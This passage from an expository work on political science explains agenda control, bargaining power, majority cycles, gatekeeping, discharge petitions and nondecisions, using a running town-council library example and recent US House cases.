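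In 1991, the average committee member's district got $55 million and the average other district $6 million. In 1998, the figures were $38 million and $14 million. Representatives whose districts need roads may be keener to join the committee, which could explain part of the gap. Knight therefore compared districts whose representatives joined or left the committee between the two bills, and estimated that a seat still brought a district about $33 million. This is good evidence that the power to propose brings a district more money, although he could match districts only approximately because their boundaries had changed.

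The model's more detailed predictions were less accurate. Given the number of districts that received money, a committee seat should have been worth at least $57 million in 1991, but Knight's estimate was $49 million. The 1998 estimate of $25 million was above that year's minimum of $20 million, but 82% of districts got something, when a bare majority should have been enough. The committee may have wanted votes to spare, because one member had won the right to move an amendment deleting every project and the president was threatening a veto. Steve Largent, a congressman from Oklahoma, said someone had offered his office $15 million in projects and that his vote "was not for sale".

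Coalition governments fit the model less well. The party that forms the government proposes how to divide the ministries, so it should get more than its proportional share. But Frechette and colleagues note that parties get ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they bring to the coalition, a pattern called Gamson's law. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) offer a partial explanation. In a model close to Baron and Ferejohn's, they find that a party's power is proportional to its votes, because several small parties can usually replace a large one. That would explain why the other partners' shares are proportional to their seats, but the proposing party should still keep whatever ministries are left.

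The premium may be missing because parties expect to deal with each other again, because few partners are close enough in ideology to be real alternatives, or because parties regard seats as a fair basis for a claim. In Baranski and Morton's data, proposers with more votes asked for more even when the extra votes gave them no extra power, though this effect faded with practice.

### Choosing the rules for several approvers

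Rotating the right to propose spreads the advantage over time. If a different councillor draws up the repair plan each year, every ward eventually gets a turn. But a fixed order within a single negotiation can concentrate the advantage. Ali, Bernheim and Fan, in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, show that if members can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round ahead, the first proposer gets everything, however patient the others are. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol propose in that order. If Carol expects Bob to take everything when his turn comes, she gains nothing by refusing Ann's plan, so Ann can take everything too. Real people would probably refuse such a plan, but it is safer to choose the next proposer by lot after each refusal.

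Allowing amendments makes the division more equal but takes longer, especially in larger groups. Britz and Gersbach therefore suggest letting a small, representative committee work under an open rule and then putting its plan to the full body under a closed one. The approvers should also settle the rule before they see the plan. In 1991 and 1998, the House voted to restrict amendments after the list of projects was public. Members were more likely to vote for the restriction if their districts were due to receive more, since many of them then had something to lose from an open debate.

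A proposer who needs more votes must pay more partners. In the five-member council with δ = 1, the proposer keeps $600,000 if she needs three votes, $400,000 if she needs four, and $200,000, an equal share, if she needs all five. A higher threshold also limits how much the library director can get. If a refusal would leave the library with $600,000, requiring four votes instead of three makes the councillor who wants $900,000 decisive, which lowers the director's maximum from $1.4 million to $1.2 million.

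Requiring broader agreement again causes delay, and it strengthens the position of anyone whose vote is indispensable. Baranski and Morton's survey of the experiments includes one by Miller and Vanberg (2013), in which groups of three took longer to agree under unanimity than under majority rule. In another, by Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), a single member had a veto. Agreements took longer, and veto holders kept more when proposing than other proposers did. A council that wants broader agreement should therefore raise the number of votes required without making any particular councillor's consent essential.

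## Who decides the order of the votes

The proposals discussed so far each faced a single vote, but many bodies vote several times before they settle a matter, perhaps on an amendment, then on a rival amendment, then on the amended plan. Whoever arranges these votes can steer the result, even if she has no vote herself and every step needs a majority.

### A majority cycle

Suppose three councillors must choose one of four plans for the library: w, x, y or z. Plan z is the current arrangement and continues if nothing replaces it. The director has no vote but decides which plan the councillors vote on next. The rankings below come from an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023).

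| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | w | x | y | z |
| Councillor 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Councillor 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Councillor 3 | y | z | w | x |

Suppose also that the councillors vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for the plan she prefers in each pairing. The director first puts y against z, and y wins with the votes of councillors 2 and 3. Next x defeats y with the votes of councillors 1 and 2. Finally w defeats x with the votes of councillors 1 and 3, and the director ends the voting.

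The director has won her favourite plan, w, through three majority votes, yet all three councillors prefer z, where they started. A fourth vote between w and z would restore z unanimously, and the sequence could begin again. Each councillor ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a majority cycle, so the result depends on where the voting stops.

Cycles cannot arise over a single budget figure when preferences are single-peaked, but they arise easily once a proposal has more than one part.

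### How far a series of votes can lead

Suppose the library's budget has two parts, books and buildings. Ann wants $100,000 for each. Bob wants $160,000 for books and $100,000 for buildings, and Carol wants the reverse. Given two budgets, each of them prefers the one closer to their own on a graph of book spending against building spending.

| | Books | Buildings | Who prefers it to the budget before |
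|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $130,000 | $130,000 | |
| First vote | $80,000 | $130,000 | Ann and Carol |
| Second vote | $130,000 | $170,000 | Bob and Carol |
| Third vote | $130,000 | $40,000 | Ann and Bob |
| Fourth vote | $210,000 | $130,000 | Bob and Carol |

After four votes the town spends $340,000 in total, although nobody wanted more than $260,000. All three councillors prefer the budget they started with.

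The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such paths usually exist. When options differ in two or more dimensions and voters prefer options closer to their ideal points, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, except in the rare case where the voters' ideal points balance each other around a central one. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, as long as no two voters' preferences are the same, even over a small range of options. Norman Schofield showed in 1978 that, with enough dimensions, the path can consist of small steps, so nobody has to propose anything outlandish.

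These results, which became known as the chaos theorems, show that a sequence of votes leading to the setter's preferred outcome exists. They don't predict that legislatures will behave chaotically. To carry out the sequence, a setter must know what the voters want, be free to make any proposal as often as she likes, and face voters who never consider where the votes will lead.

### The flying club

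*On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) describes an attempt to do this in a real decision. Levine and Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose how many aircraft to keep and of which types. Earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda, and the club chose a fleet they favoured.

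A meeting can't compare a few hundred fleets two at a time, so someone has to sort them into groups and let the members eliminate whole groups at once. Levine and Plott claimed that the grouping strongly influences which fleet is left at the end, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically.

The way the first vote groups the library's four plans can decide which plan wins. Suppose each councillor votes for the group that contains her favourite plan. If the first vote is between {w, x} and {y, z}, the second group wins and y then defeats z. If it is between {w, z} and {x, y}, the committee ends with x, and if it is between {x, z} and {w, y}, it ends with z. Each grouping could look like a sensible opening question, such as whether to build on the present site or whether to borrow.

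One meeting can't establish that the agenda made the difference, because the members might have chosen the same fleet anyway, so Levine and Plott also ran several series of experiments. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that controlling only the agenda appears to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide a range of circumstances this was. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) identifies free conversation as an important limit on this effect, which was clear in experiments that severely restricted talk among members. People who can talk freely may discover that most of them want an option the next vote would eliminate, and agree to save it. But talk doesn't reliably protect a group from agenda control, since it helped the proposer in the bargaining experiments described earlier.

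### Voters who look ahead

If the councillors know the director's whole list in advance and vote with the final result in mind, the order y, x, w produces y instead of w. They can see that w would defeat x in the last vote but lose to y. Choosing x in the second round would therefore lead to w, so councillors 2 and 3, who prefer y to w, vote for y.

The director can do better with a different list. If she schedules x first and y second, rejecting x would lead to a vote between y and z, which y would win. A majority prefers x to y, so the councillors accept x, even though a majority would choose z over x in a straight vote.

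No fixed agenda can get her w. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that when voters are far-sighted, a fixed agenda can produce only options that the starting point does not cover. One option covers another if a majority prefers the first to the second and every option that defeats the first also defeats the second. Here the starting point, z, covers w, because z defeats w and so does y, the only plan that defeats z. But z does not cover x, because y defeats z and loses to x. Equivalently, a fixed agenda can produce only options one or two majority votes away from the starting point, and w is three away.

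A fixed agenda can be a strong protection for voters. According to Ali and colleagues, McKelvey showed in 1986 that if voters want similar things, such an agenda cannot take them far from where they started.

### Why legislatures look stable

Even when voters are sincere, rules that restrict what anyone can propose may keep the outcome from moving far. Shepsle argued in 1979 that legislatures achieve stability by dividing their work among committees, each with its own subject, and by barring amendments on other subjects. If Ann, Bob and Carol must vote on books and buildings separately, the median figure for each is $100,000, and no other figure can beat it. This result is stable and exactly what Ann wants, but Bob and Carol, who form a majority, would both prefer the original $130,000 for each. The rules don't let them propose the two amounts as a package. Under such rules, power comes from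 how the subjects are divided instead of from the order of the votes.

Gordon Tullock put more weight on what the members do. In 1967 he argued that with many voters, any cycling would stay within a small area near the centre of opinion. In 1981 he pointed to vote trading to explain why there was so much stability. Members who trade votes support each other's projects and so settle many matters together.

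Historians and political scientists also disagree about how often cycles occur. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that agenda control undermines the idea of a coherent will of the people, and he cited cases from American history. In one, a 1956 bill on federal aid for building schools failed in the House of Representatives after members amended it to deny the money to segregated schools. Riker believed that a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended one. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the evidence did not establish the cycles. In the schools case, the House never held a final vote on the original bill, so anyone who claims a cycle has to infer how that vote would have gone.

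Mackie's objection is a good reason to doubt that cycles are common in well-documented votes. But the same gap in the record makes cycles hard to rule out. The library director stops holding votes once she reaches w, so the minutes show three clear majorities and no cycle.

### A setter who responds to each vote

Shepsle and Weingast assume the setter fixes her list in advance. Ali and colleagues asked what happens if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, an arrangement they call real-time agenda control. Each winning plan becomes the one to beat in the next round, and the winner of the final round takes effect. The setter can't commit to later proposals in advance, and the voters foresee what she will do.

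With three rounds, the library director gets w even from far-sighted councillors. The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

- In the last round, the director proposes her favourite among the plans that will pass. If z is the plan to beat, that is y. If y is, she proposes x, and if x is, she proposes w.
- With two rounds left and z in place, she proposes y. If it passes, the last round produces x, and if it fails, the last round produces y. A majority prefers x to y, so y passes and the final result is x.
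- With three rounds left and z in place, she again proposes y. If it fails, the previous step shows that the committee will end with x. If it passes, she can move on to x and then to w. Councillors 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y.

All three councillors would rather keep z, but they cannot keep it by rejecting the first proposal, because everyone knows that councillors 2 and 3 would accept y over z in the last round. Councillors 1 and 3 understand where the votes are leading and support every step, because the alternative has become x. Understanding the agenda doesn't protect them unless they can bind themselves to refuse later offers.

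Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point if and only if preferences are "manipulable". Preferences are manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. If the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, one round fewer than the number of options is enough.

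The condition fails for a single budget figure, since a budget between the median's ideal point and the director's stays where it is, as in the setter model. It also fails in two dimensions if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideal points, for example if the director wants far more than Ann, Bob and Carol do for both books and buildings. It almost always holds when there are three or more dimensions and voters judge options by their distance from their ideal points. A director who can make no further gains with two subjects can therefore gain by adding a third, such as opening hours, even if the present hours already suit her.

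Adding a sum of money to divide has the same effect. Suppose each of the five wards would get $200,000 for repairs by default, and the director may propose any other division, including a share for the library. She can take two wards' money with the votes of the other three councillors. The two left with nothing can then join one of the others to take the money from two more wards. In a third vote, the four councillors with nothing can outvote the fifth. Token payments would remove any doubt about how an indifferent councillor votes. The director ends up with nearly all of the $1 million. The proposer in the earlier bargaining model kept only $600,000, because a refusal might have let someone else propose.

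The result also holds when councillors are far-sighted. Ali and colleagues calculate that, with n voters and q votes needed to pass a proposal, the setter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. With five voters, that is three rounds under a simple majority and five if four votes are needed. Requiring more votes slows the setter down, but the theorem still applies unless the rule gives some voter a veto. The result is also the same whether a successful motion ends the debate or sets the plan for the next round.

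### Deadlines

The setter's power depends on everyone knowing when the last vote will take place. Ali and colleagues compare their model with work by Diermeier and Fong (2011) and by Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in which the setter can keep proposing indefinitely. The director then does much worse. Starting from z, she gets only y, her third choice. Once y is in place, councillors 2 and 3 refuse x because adopting it would let her propose w and win, and they prefer y to w.

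With a deadline, she can propose x in the last round and the councillors can be sure that w will not follow. Her own promise not to propose w would not be credible, so she has a reason to create a deadline, for instance by declaring a crisis or by attaching her plan to a measure that must pass by a certain date. If the councillors are dividing money by majority rule, she needs only about three rounds' notice of the deadline.

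The theorem applies to people who know each other's preferences and can reason backwards through every possible vote. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy and that interest groups give more to legislators with procedural powers. Both findings fit the theorem, but they would also fit simpler explanations, such as a chair's power to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

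### When the order makes no difference

A committee is safe from this kind of manipulation if one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, because that option wins under any order. Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out*, a University of Luxembourg discussion paper, that the same condition exposes a committee to outside interests when the committee decides repeatedly and learns from experience.

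Suppose the council chooses a catalogue system for the library each year and learns about a system only by using it. Left alone, it would choose system B in the first year and then, after trying B, system A in the next two. If the company that sells A gets the council to adopt A in the first year instead, the plan could backfire. After trying A, the council might switch to a third system, C, and never return to A, so the company would have one year of sales instead of two.

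This can't happen if one system always defeats all the others. B was that system at the start, and the council has since learned something only about A, so in the second year it must choose either A or B. If it chooses B, then by the third year it has tried both systems, as it would have without the company's interference, and it chooses A. The company gets at least as many years as before. Anesi and Yu prove a general version that allows for uncertainty about what the council will learn. They conclude that every such committee is open to manipulation through either its agenda or outside influence.

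That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. They define exposure to outside interests to mean that pushing an option in one period leads the committee to adopt it more often later. This doesn't mean that outsiders can easily push the option, or that doing so is worth the cost. A council whose preferences leave no room for agenda control may still be well protected if it has good rules on lobbying.

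### Taking control of the order

The approvers should find out who may change the order of the votes once voting has begun. They have reason to worry if the proposer's next motion depends on how the last vote went, if adopted plans keep coming back for revision while rejected ones never do, or if a settled matter suddenly becomes part of the package. A deadline the proposer announced late is another warning sign.

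Fixing the order in advance stops the director from adapting her proposals, which in the example keeps her from getting w, but in other cases it can help her. Suppose a majority preferred x to each of the other plans, y to z, and w to y. If the director chose proposals as she went, she would end up with x, because everyone would expect her to offer it in the last round. If she fixed a list of w followed by y, she could get w, because rejecting w would lead to y and x would never come up. Someone other than the director should therefore draw up the list, and any councillor should be able to add a plan to it.

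A simple additional rule is to hold a final vote between the surviving plan and the committee's starting plan, with no further proposals allowed afterward. Neither w nor x could beat the starting plan, z, in that vote, so the most the director could get is y. The director can then gain no more from a long series of votes than from a single offer, but the rule offers little protection if the approvers cannot tolerate the starting plan.

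The councillors can rank all the options at once instead of voting on pairs. If each gives three points to her favourite, two to the next and one to the third, z gets six points, y five, x four and w, the director's favourite, three. The rankings also show any cycle before the committee makes its choice. But councillors can still vote strategically. For example, Councillor 3, who prefers y, could stop z from winning by ranking it last. The proposer may also influence the result by choosing which plans go on the ballot. The committee should settle the scoring rule before it sees the plans.

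Splitting a bundle into separate votes removes the extra dimensions that an agenda setter can use to steer the outcome. It works best for unrelated items, such as a ward's road repairs and the library's opening hours. When the parts affect each other, as when books and buildings compete for the same money, separate votes can leave the council with a combination that most members dislike. It is then better to keep the package together and let any councillor propose a different one.

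## What never reaches the approver

All the votes discussed so far took place because somebody made a proposal. If a matter never comes up, the existing arrangement continues, so anyone who can keep the matter off the agenda can protect that arrangement without winning a vote. Political scientists call this power gatekeeping.

### The blocked zone

Suppose only the chair of the council's library committee can put the library's opening hours on the council's agenda, but any councillor can then propose an amendment. The council therefore settles on 50 hours a week, which the median councillor prefers. The chair would like 30, and she and the median councillor both dislike too many hours as much as too few. She knows that raising the matter leads to 50 hours, so she raises it only if she prefers 50 to the present hours. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this kind of arrangement in 1983.

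| Present hours | Distance from the chair's 30 | What the chair does | Resulting hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | raises the matter | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | holds it back | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | holds it back | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | raises the matter | 50 |

The chair's ideal point is 20 hours from 50, so she holds the matter back whenever the present hours are less than 20 from her ideal, between 10 and 50. If the gatekeeper's ideal point is g and the median's is m, which is higher, the blocked zone runs from 2g − m to m. The zone is twice as wide as the distance between g and m, so a chair who wanted 45 hours would block changes only when the present hours are between 40 and 50.

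The chair and a majority of the council would prefer to open the library for 30 hours rather than 20, but if she proposes 30, the council will amend it to 50, so she proposes nothing. Under a closed rule she could propose 30 and it would pass. The council's right to amend, which helps it once it has a proposal, can therefore deter the chair from making one.

The council would sometimes do better if the chair had a veto instead of gatekeeping power, and the chair would never do worse. Suppose the council could take up the hours whenever it liked, but the chair could reject the result. Starting from 20 hours, the council would pass 40, which the chair likes exactly as much as 20 and the median councillor likes much more. From any other starting point, the veto produces either the same hours as gatekeeping or hours that the council likes better and that leave the chair no worse off. *Gatekeeping*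 (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2006) reaches this conclusion for a family of such models and raises the question of why a body that writes its own rules would ever create a gatekeeper.

### Party leaders as gatekeepers

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins gave the best-known answer in two books on the US House of Representatives, *Legislative Leviathan* (1993) and *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They described the majority party as a cartel whose members let committee chairs, the Rules Committee and the Speaker decide which bills reach the floor. In return, these leaders hold back bills that most of the party opposes, which Cox and McCubbins called negative agenda control. Members accept the arrangement because bills that split the party would damage its reputation with voters. In terms of the model, the gatekeeper is the median member of the majority party.

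If the theory is right, a bill that most of the majority party opposes should almost never pass, because it should never come to a vote. To test this, Cox and McCubbins calculated roll rates. A party is rolled when most of its members vote against a bill and the bill passes anyway. If the House holds 400 final votes on bills and the majority party is rolled on 6 of them, its roll rate is 1.5%. In *Setting the Agenda*, whose data go back to 1877, the majority party's rate was in the low single digits in most Congresses, while the minority party's was usually several times as high. More recently the majority's rate has been close to zero. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner, 2023) puts it below 0.5% of final votes on bills between 2013 and 2021.

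Keith Krehbiel objected in 2007 that a legislature in which parties control nothing could produce a similar pattern. Suppose nine legislators have ideal points at 10, 20 and so on up to 90, with the seven from 30 to 90 in one party and the other two in another. Any of them can propose anything, so every policy they take up moves to the median, 50. Most of the larger party opposes the move only if the existing policy is between 50 and 70, while the smaller party opposes it whenever the policy is below 50. If existing policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the majority has a roll rate of 20% and the minority 50%, even though nobody has blocked anything.

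The roll rates in this example depend on the size of the majority. If the larger party has only the five members from 50 to 90, both parties' rates are 40%. House majorities between 2013 and 2021 held less than 60% of the seats, so on this reasoning they should have lost fairly often. But existing policies may not be evenly spread. A party that has just won an election inherits laws written by its opponents, and most of its members will be glad to see those laws move to the new median. We therefore cannot tell from roll rates alone whether party leaders are keeping bills from the floor.

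Changes in the rules are better evidence, because legislators' opinions should stay about the same when a rule changes. Shor and Kistner describe a 2010 article by Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins on two states where the rules on agenda control changed. In both, majority roll rates were higher when the rules guaranteed bills a vote in committee and, if they passed there, on the floor. Shor and Kistner also cite Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman, who compared all the states in 1999–2000 and found lower majority roll rates where committees could block bills. That comparison is weaker evidence because chambers differ in many other ways, but its result is consistent with the 2010 findings.

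Shor and Kistner's data cover 687,415 floor votes in all 50 states from 2011 to 2023. The majority roll rate averaged 1.2% overall, 1.6% under Republican majorities and 0.4% under Democratic ones. In the New Hampshire House, it was 4.5% under Republicans, fell to 0.9% during two years of Democratic control, and rose to 20% when Republicans returned. The rules that earlier researchers emphasised rarely change, so they can't explain swings like these. Republican majorities with a wider spread of opinion lost more often, which suggests that a divided party may be unwilling or unable to use its blocking powers. In both parties, larger majorities lost less often, as Krehbiel's account predicts.

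Shor and Kistner's data include about a million bills but fewer floor votes, because the typical bill died without a vote. Roll rates count only votes that took place, so a chamber whose leaders block a hundred popular bills can have the same roll rate as a chamber with nothing to block.

Gatekeepers can also stop amendments. Shor and Kistner found that majority parties in state legislatures defeated measures they opposed far more often in floor votes before final passage, when the minority can offer amendments, than in final votes. US House leaders can prevent many of these earlier votes. The House Rules Committee Democrats (2025), who wanted to embarrass their opponents, calculated that the committee's Republican majority had blocked over 6,000 amendments under Speaker Mike Johnson, including 89% of Democratic amendments, 64% of bipartisan ones and even 54% of Republican ones.

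### Why a majority puts up with it

A majority that dislikes its gatekeepers could rewrite the rules, but it has some reasons not to. A legislature has time for only a small share of the bills its members introduce, so someone has to choose which ones it considers. Members may also be grateful when leaders spare them a public vote that would anger either their party or their constituents.

A majority that forces a bill out of a hostile congressional committee may still find members of that committee negotiating the final text. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argued that much of a committee's power comes from the last stage of lawmaking, when a conference reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill.

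### Forcing a vote with 218 signatures

House members can bypass the gatekeepers with a discharge petition. Any member can file one once a bill has been in committee for at least 30 legislative days, and if 218 of the 435 members sign it, they can force a vote. In principle, then, gatekeepers cannot stop a majority from bringing a bill to a vote.

For most of the rule's history, few petitions got that far. According to Brookings Institution figures in Leader's Edge (2026), an insurance trade magazine, members filed 676 petitions after 1935, about 4% gathered enough signatures, and only seven bills became law. These numbers understate the rule's effect, because leaders sometimes give way before a petition succeeds. According to a Congressional Research Service count cited by Don Wolfensberger in The Hill, the House adopted 26 of the 563 petitions filed from 1931 to 2002 and took up the subjects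 of another 42 by other means.

Petitions have recently become much more successful. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) counted eight that had reached 218 signatures since the start of 2025, more than in any other Congress since the procedure took its modern form. At least two more had reached 218 by November 2026. Republicans held a very small majority, so a petition signed by every Democrat needed only a few Republican signatures.

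Even so, far fewer Republicans signed the petitions than voted for the bills. Seven signed a petition for a bill to speed up negotiations on union contracts, but 28 voted for the bill, according to a Republican congressman quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026). Four signed the petition for a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the bill then passed by 427 votes to 1.

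Members are reluctant to sign a discharge petition because the list is public and signing defies their own leaders. Leader's Edge says leaders can see who has signed and put pressure on anyone who might complete the list. Virginia Foxx, who chairs the House Rules Committee, told the Washington Examiner that nobody in the majority should ever sign one. President Trump opposed the Epstein petition, and two of the four Republicans behind it have since suffered politically for breaking with him. Marjorie Taylor Greene resigned during a feud with him, and Thomas Massie lost his primary to a challenger Trump backed. Both had quarrelled with Trump over other matters too, so the petition may not have been decisive. But only four Republicans signed Massie's second petition, to let survivors and others sue over files the government was still withholding, and all four were already due to leave the House,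 according to ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026).

Leaders can also use a recess to delay a vote. In September 2026 Speaker Johnson sent the House home early, before Massie could get his second vote. The Associated Press' *Speaker Johnson recesses the House early* cites a tally showing that the House had by then lost a net 24 of its scheduled days that year, about a quarter of the total. A recess also pauses a petition's waiting periods, which are counted in legislative days.

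Leaders can also respond to a petition by offering a substitute. The Major Richard Star Act would let about 59,000 veterans with combat injuries collect both their military retirement pay and their disability compensation in full. A petition for it reached 218 signatures in September 2026. The day before the vote in November, Republican leaders brought up their own version, which would have paid for the change by reducing disability compensation for some future veterans. It passed without a recorded vote after Democrats failed to ask for one in time, according to Boston 25 News' *House approves bill to boost compensation for many veterans*. NBC Palm Springs' *House Passes Major Richard Star Act to End 'Wounded Veteran Tax'* (2026) reported that the petitioners' version then passed by 392 votes to 18. The two votes don't show how many members would have chosen the leaders' cheaper version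 if they had been able to pass only one.

The results also suggest that leaders block bills for different reasons. Only 28 Republicans voted for the union bill, so it was the kind of measure that Cox and McCubbins expect leaders to hold back. The Epstein bill doesn't fit their theory as well, since nearly every Republican voted for it. The leaders may have been protecting the president more than their own members, or many members may have wanted to avoid a vote but not dared to oppose the bill in public. Trump also dropped his opposition and endorsed the bill, so 427 votes is a poor measure of its support while leaders were holding it back.

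Forcing a vote in the House is only a partial remedy, because the bill still needs approval from the Senate and usually the president. By June 2026, six of the bills had passed the House and only the first Epstein bill had become law. The second passed the House by 419 to 4 on 1 December, and the Senate approved it without objection the next day, as CBS News' *Senate approves new Epstein files bill to compel DOJ to release* reported.

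### Issues that nobody raises

A discharge petition works only if somebody has already written a bill. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that power can also keep issues from becoming proposals at all. They were responding to studies of American cities, especially Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), that measured power by who won the important disputes. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that winning disputes is one face of power. The other is limiting public debate to questions that don't threaten those who benefit from the status quo.

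Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal, expect to be the only one on his side, or assume that the institution would shelve his proposal anyway. The minutes record no disagreement. Bachrach and Baratz later called such outcomes nondecisions, meaning decisions that suppress a challenge before it reaches the people who could act on it. The same could happen at the library if a librarian thinks the director's favourite branch should close but keeps quiet because she wants a promotion.

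In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power, arguing that it can also shape people's wishes, so that they accept an arrangement that harms them because they believe it is natural or cannot imagine another. To identify such a case, an observer has to establish what people would want without that influence, which is much harder than establishing what they have said or tried to say.

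### Two steel towns and a mining valley

Matthew Crenson looked for nondecisions in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with badly polluted air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary's economy, whereas East Chicago had several large employers. The company hardly campaigned against regulation. He argued that its reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the issue, and that when Gary's officials drafted a law, they tried to anticipate what the company would accept.

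Crenson also used interviews with local leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where those leaders regarded industry as powerful. This makes it less likely that Gary was a fluke, although reputation is an imprecise measure of power.

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) concerns the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky where a British-owned company held most of the land. Gaventa wanted to know why people with obvious grievances protested so little. He traced the valley's history from the company's arrival in the late nineteenth century and argued that the kinds of power reinforced each other. The company and its allies defeated early challenges, so later residents expected to lose and stopped trying, and eventually many saw their situation as inevitable. When community groups and outside supporters gave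 residents new means to act in the 1970s, some residents began to challenge the company over land, taxes and strip mining.

### Can anyone observe a non-event?

Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, who defended the study of actual disputes, thought that research on issues that never came up could prove almost anything. Countless things fail to happen in every town, so researchers must choose which of them need explaining. Polsby feared that they would choose according to their own values and then treat other people's contentment as evidence of oppression. Wolfinger pointed out in 1971 that an issue may be missing because people are satisfied, they care more about something else, or nobody has thought of it.

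Comparing similar places partly answers this objection. East Chicago's law gives a reason to expect one in Gary, so Crenson didn't have to rely on his own view of what the town should have done. But the towns differed in how much their residents depended on one employer. People in Gary may have chosen to put up with the smoke to protect their jobs. If they did, U.S. Steel's importance still explains the delay, but it is less clear that the company was suppressing anything.

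Traces of abandoned demands give more direct evidence. A nondecision of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described is an event, though few people witness it. The librarian may have drafted a memo, complained to a colleague or asked for figures on the branch's visitors. The surveillance court described earlier began to find such traces when it counted the applications that the government had changed before a final ruling. But a proposal may have been dropped because it was bad, and an idea that nobody had leaves no trace.

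The best evidence comes from what people do when a barrier is removed. If new demands appear quickly and match older private complaints, the barrier was probably holding them back. The discharge petitions meet this standard, because the bills and their sponsors existed before the House voted. Gaventa's evidence is more ambiguous, since the organisers who gave residents a way to protest could also have changed the residents' minds about what to protest against. If nobody asks for anything after a barrier is removed, Lukes can say that people's wishes have been shaped too deeply, while Polsby can say that they are content. Lukes's third dimension is therefore of little practical use to someone checking a particular proposer, but suppressed demands are worth looking for.

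### Looking for the missing options

A council can start to learn what its library director never proposes by asking her to attach to each budget a short list of the options she considered and dropped, with the reason for each. The reasons matter more than the number of options. The council can check a reason such as "the branch serves the only school without a library." But if her reason is "the council would never agree," she has made the council's decision for it. Since she can leave options off this list too, someone else should occasionally ask her staff in private what was dropped and why.

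The council should also accept proposals from outside, perhaps by promising a hearing to any plan signed by two councillors or 200 residents. The threshold should be well below a majority, because the House's experience suggests that many people who would vote for a plan won't sign a petition for it. Keeping signatures secret would also help. The House kept the names on discharge petitions secret until 1993, which protected signers from their leaders but also let members tell voters they supported a bill without signing its petition. That is a serious drawback for elected councillors, but much less of one for library staff, whose names a clerk could check and keep private.

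Comparing a town with its peers can turn up options that nobody there has thought of. The council's clerk could list what five or six similar towns have decided about their libraries in the past few years and mark anything this council has never discussed. If four of those towns have merged a small branch with a school library, the director should be able to explain why that wouldn't work here. The director may have a good reason, and the towns may also have copied each other's mistakes, so the council can use the list only to decide what to ask.

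If these checks turn up something worth considering, the council needs a right to demand a proposal on it by a fixed date. A right to ask is weaker. The European Parliament, for example, can ask the European Commission to propose a law, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. Each demand takes up the director's time, so the council might limit itself to two or three a year. A director who has to propose closing a branch she loves may write a plan that nobody could support, so the council should be free to amend it or ask somebody else for another draft.

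## Who knows more, the proposer or the approver

A council that can demand any proposal it likes still has to judge what it receives, and the library director usually knows more about the options. She knows which sites for a new branch flood and which landlords are difficult. If the councillors know too little to choose for themselves, they can't make much use of their right to decide. Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal from real authority, also modeled how much of the decision then passes to the proposer.

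### A search that both sides can make

Suppose the town is choosing among a dozen sites for a branch library. The sites look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that a blind choice would be worse than not building. One site suits the council best and another suits the director best, perhaps because it is near her office. Both sides can investigate, and each learns either what every site is worth or nothing. The council succeeds with probability E and the director with probability e. Searching harder raises these probabilities, but each increase takes more effort than the last.

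If the council knows the sites, it picks its own favourite, whatever the director recommends. If only the director knows them, the council accepts her recommendation, because her favourite is better than building nothing and a guess could be disastrous. If neither side learns anything, the town doesn't build. The council therefore chooses the site with probability E, and the director chooses it with probability (1 − E)e, which is her real authority.

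Each side's effort depends on the other's. Let b be the director's benefit from her favourite site and βb her average benefit from the council's favourite, where β is between 0 and 1. Her expected benefit is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb, minus the cost of her search.

Her work affects the choice only when the council is uninformed, so she searches until a little more effort would cost her (1 − E)b. If B is the council's benefit from its own favourite and αB its average benefit from hers, the council expects

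EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of its search.

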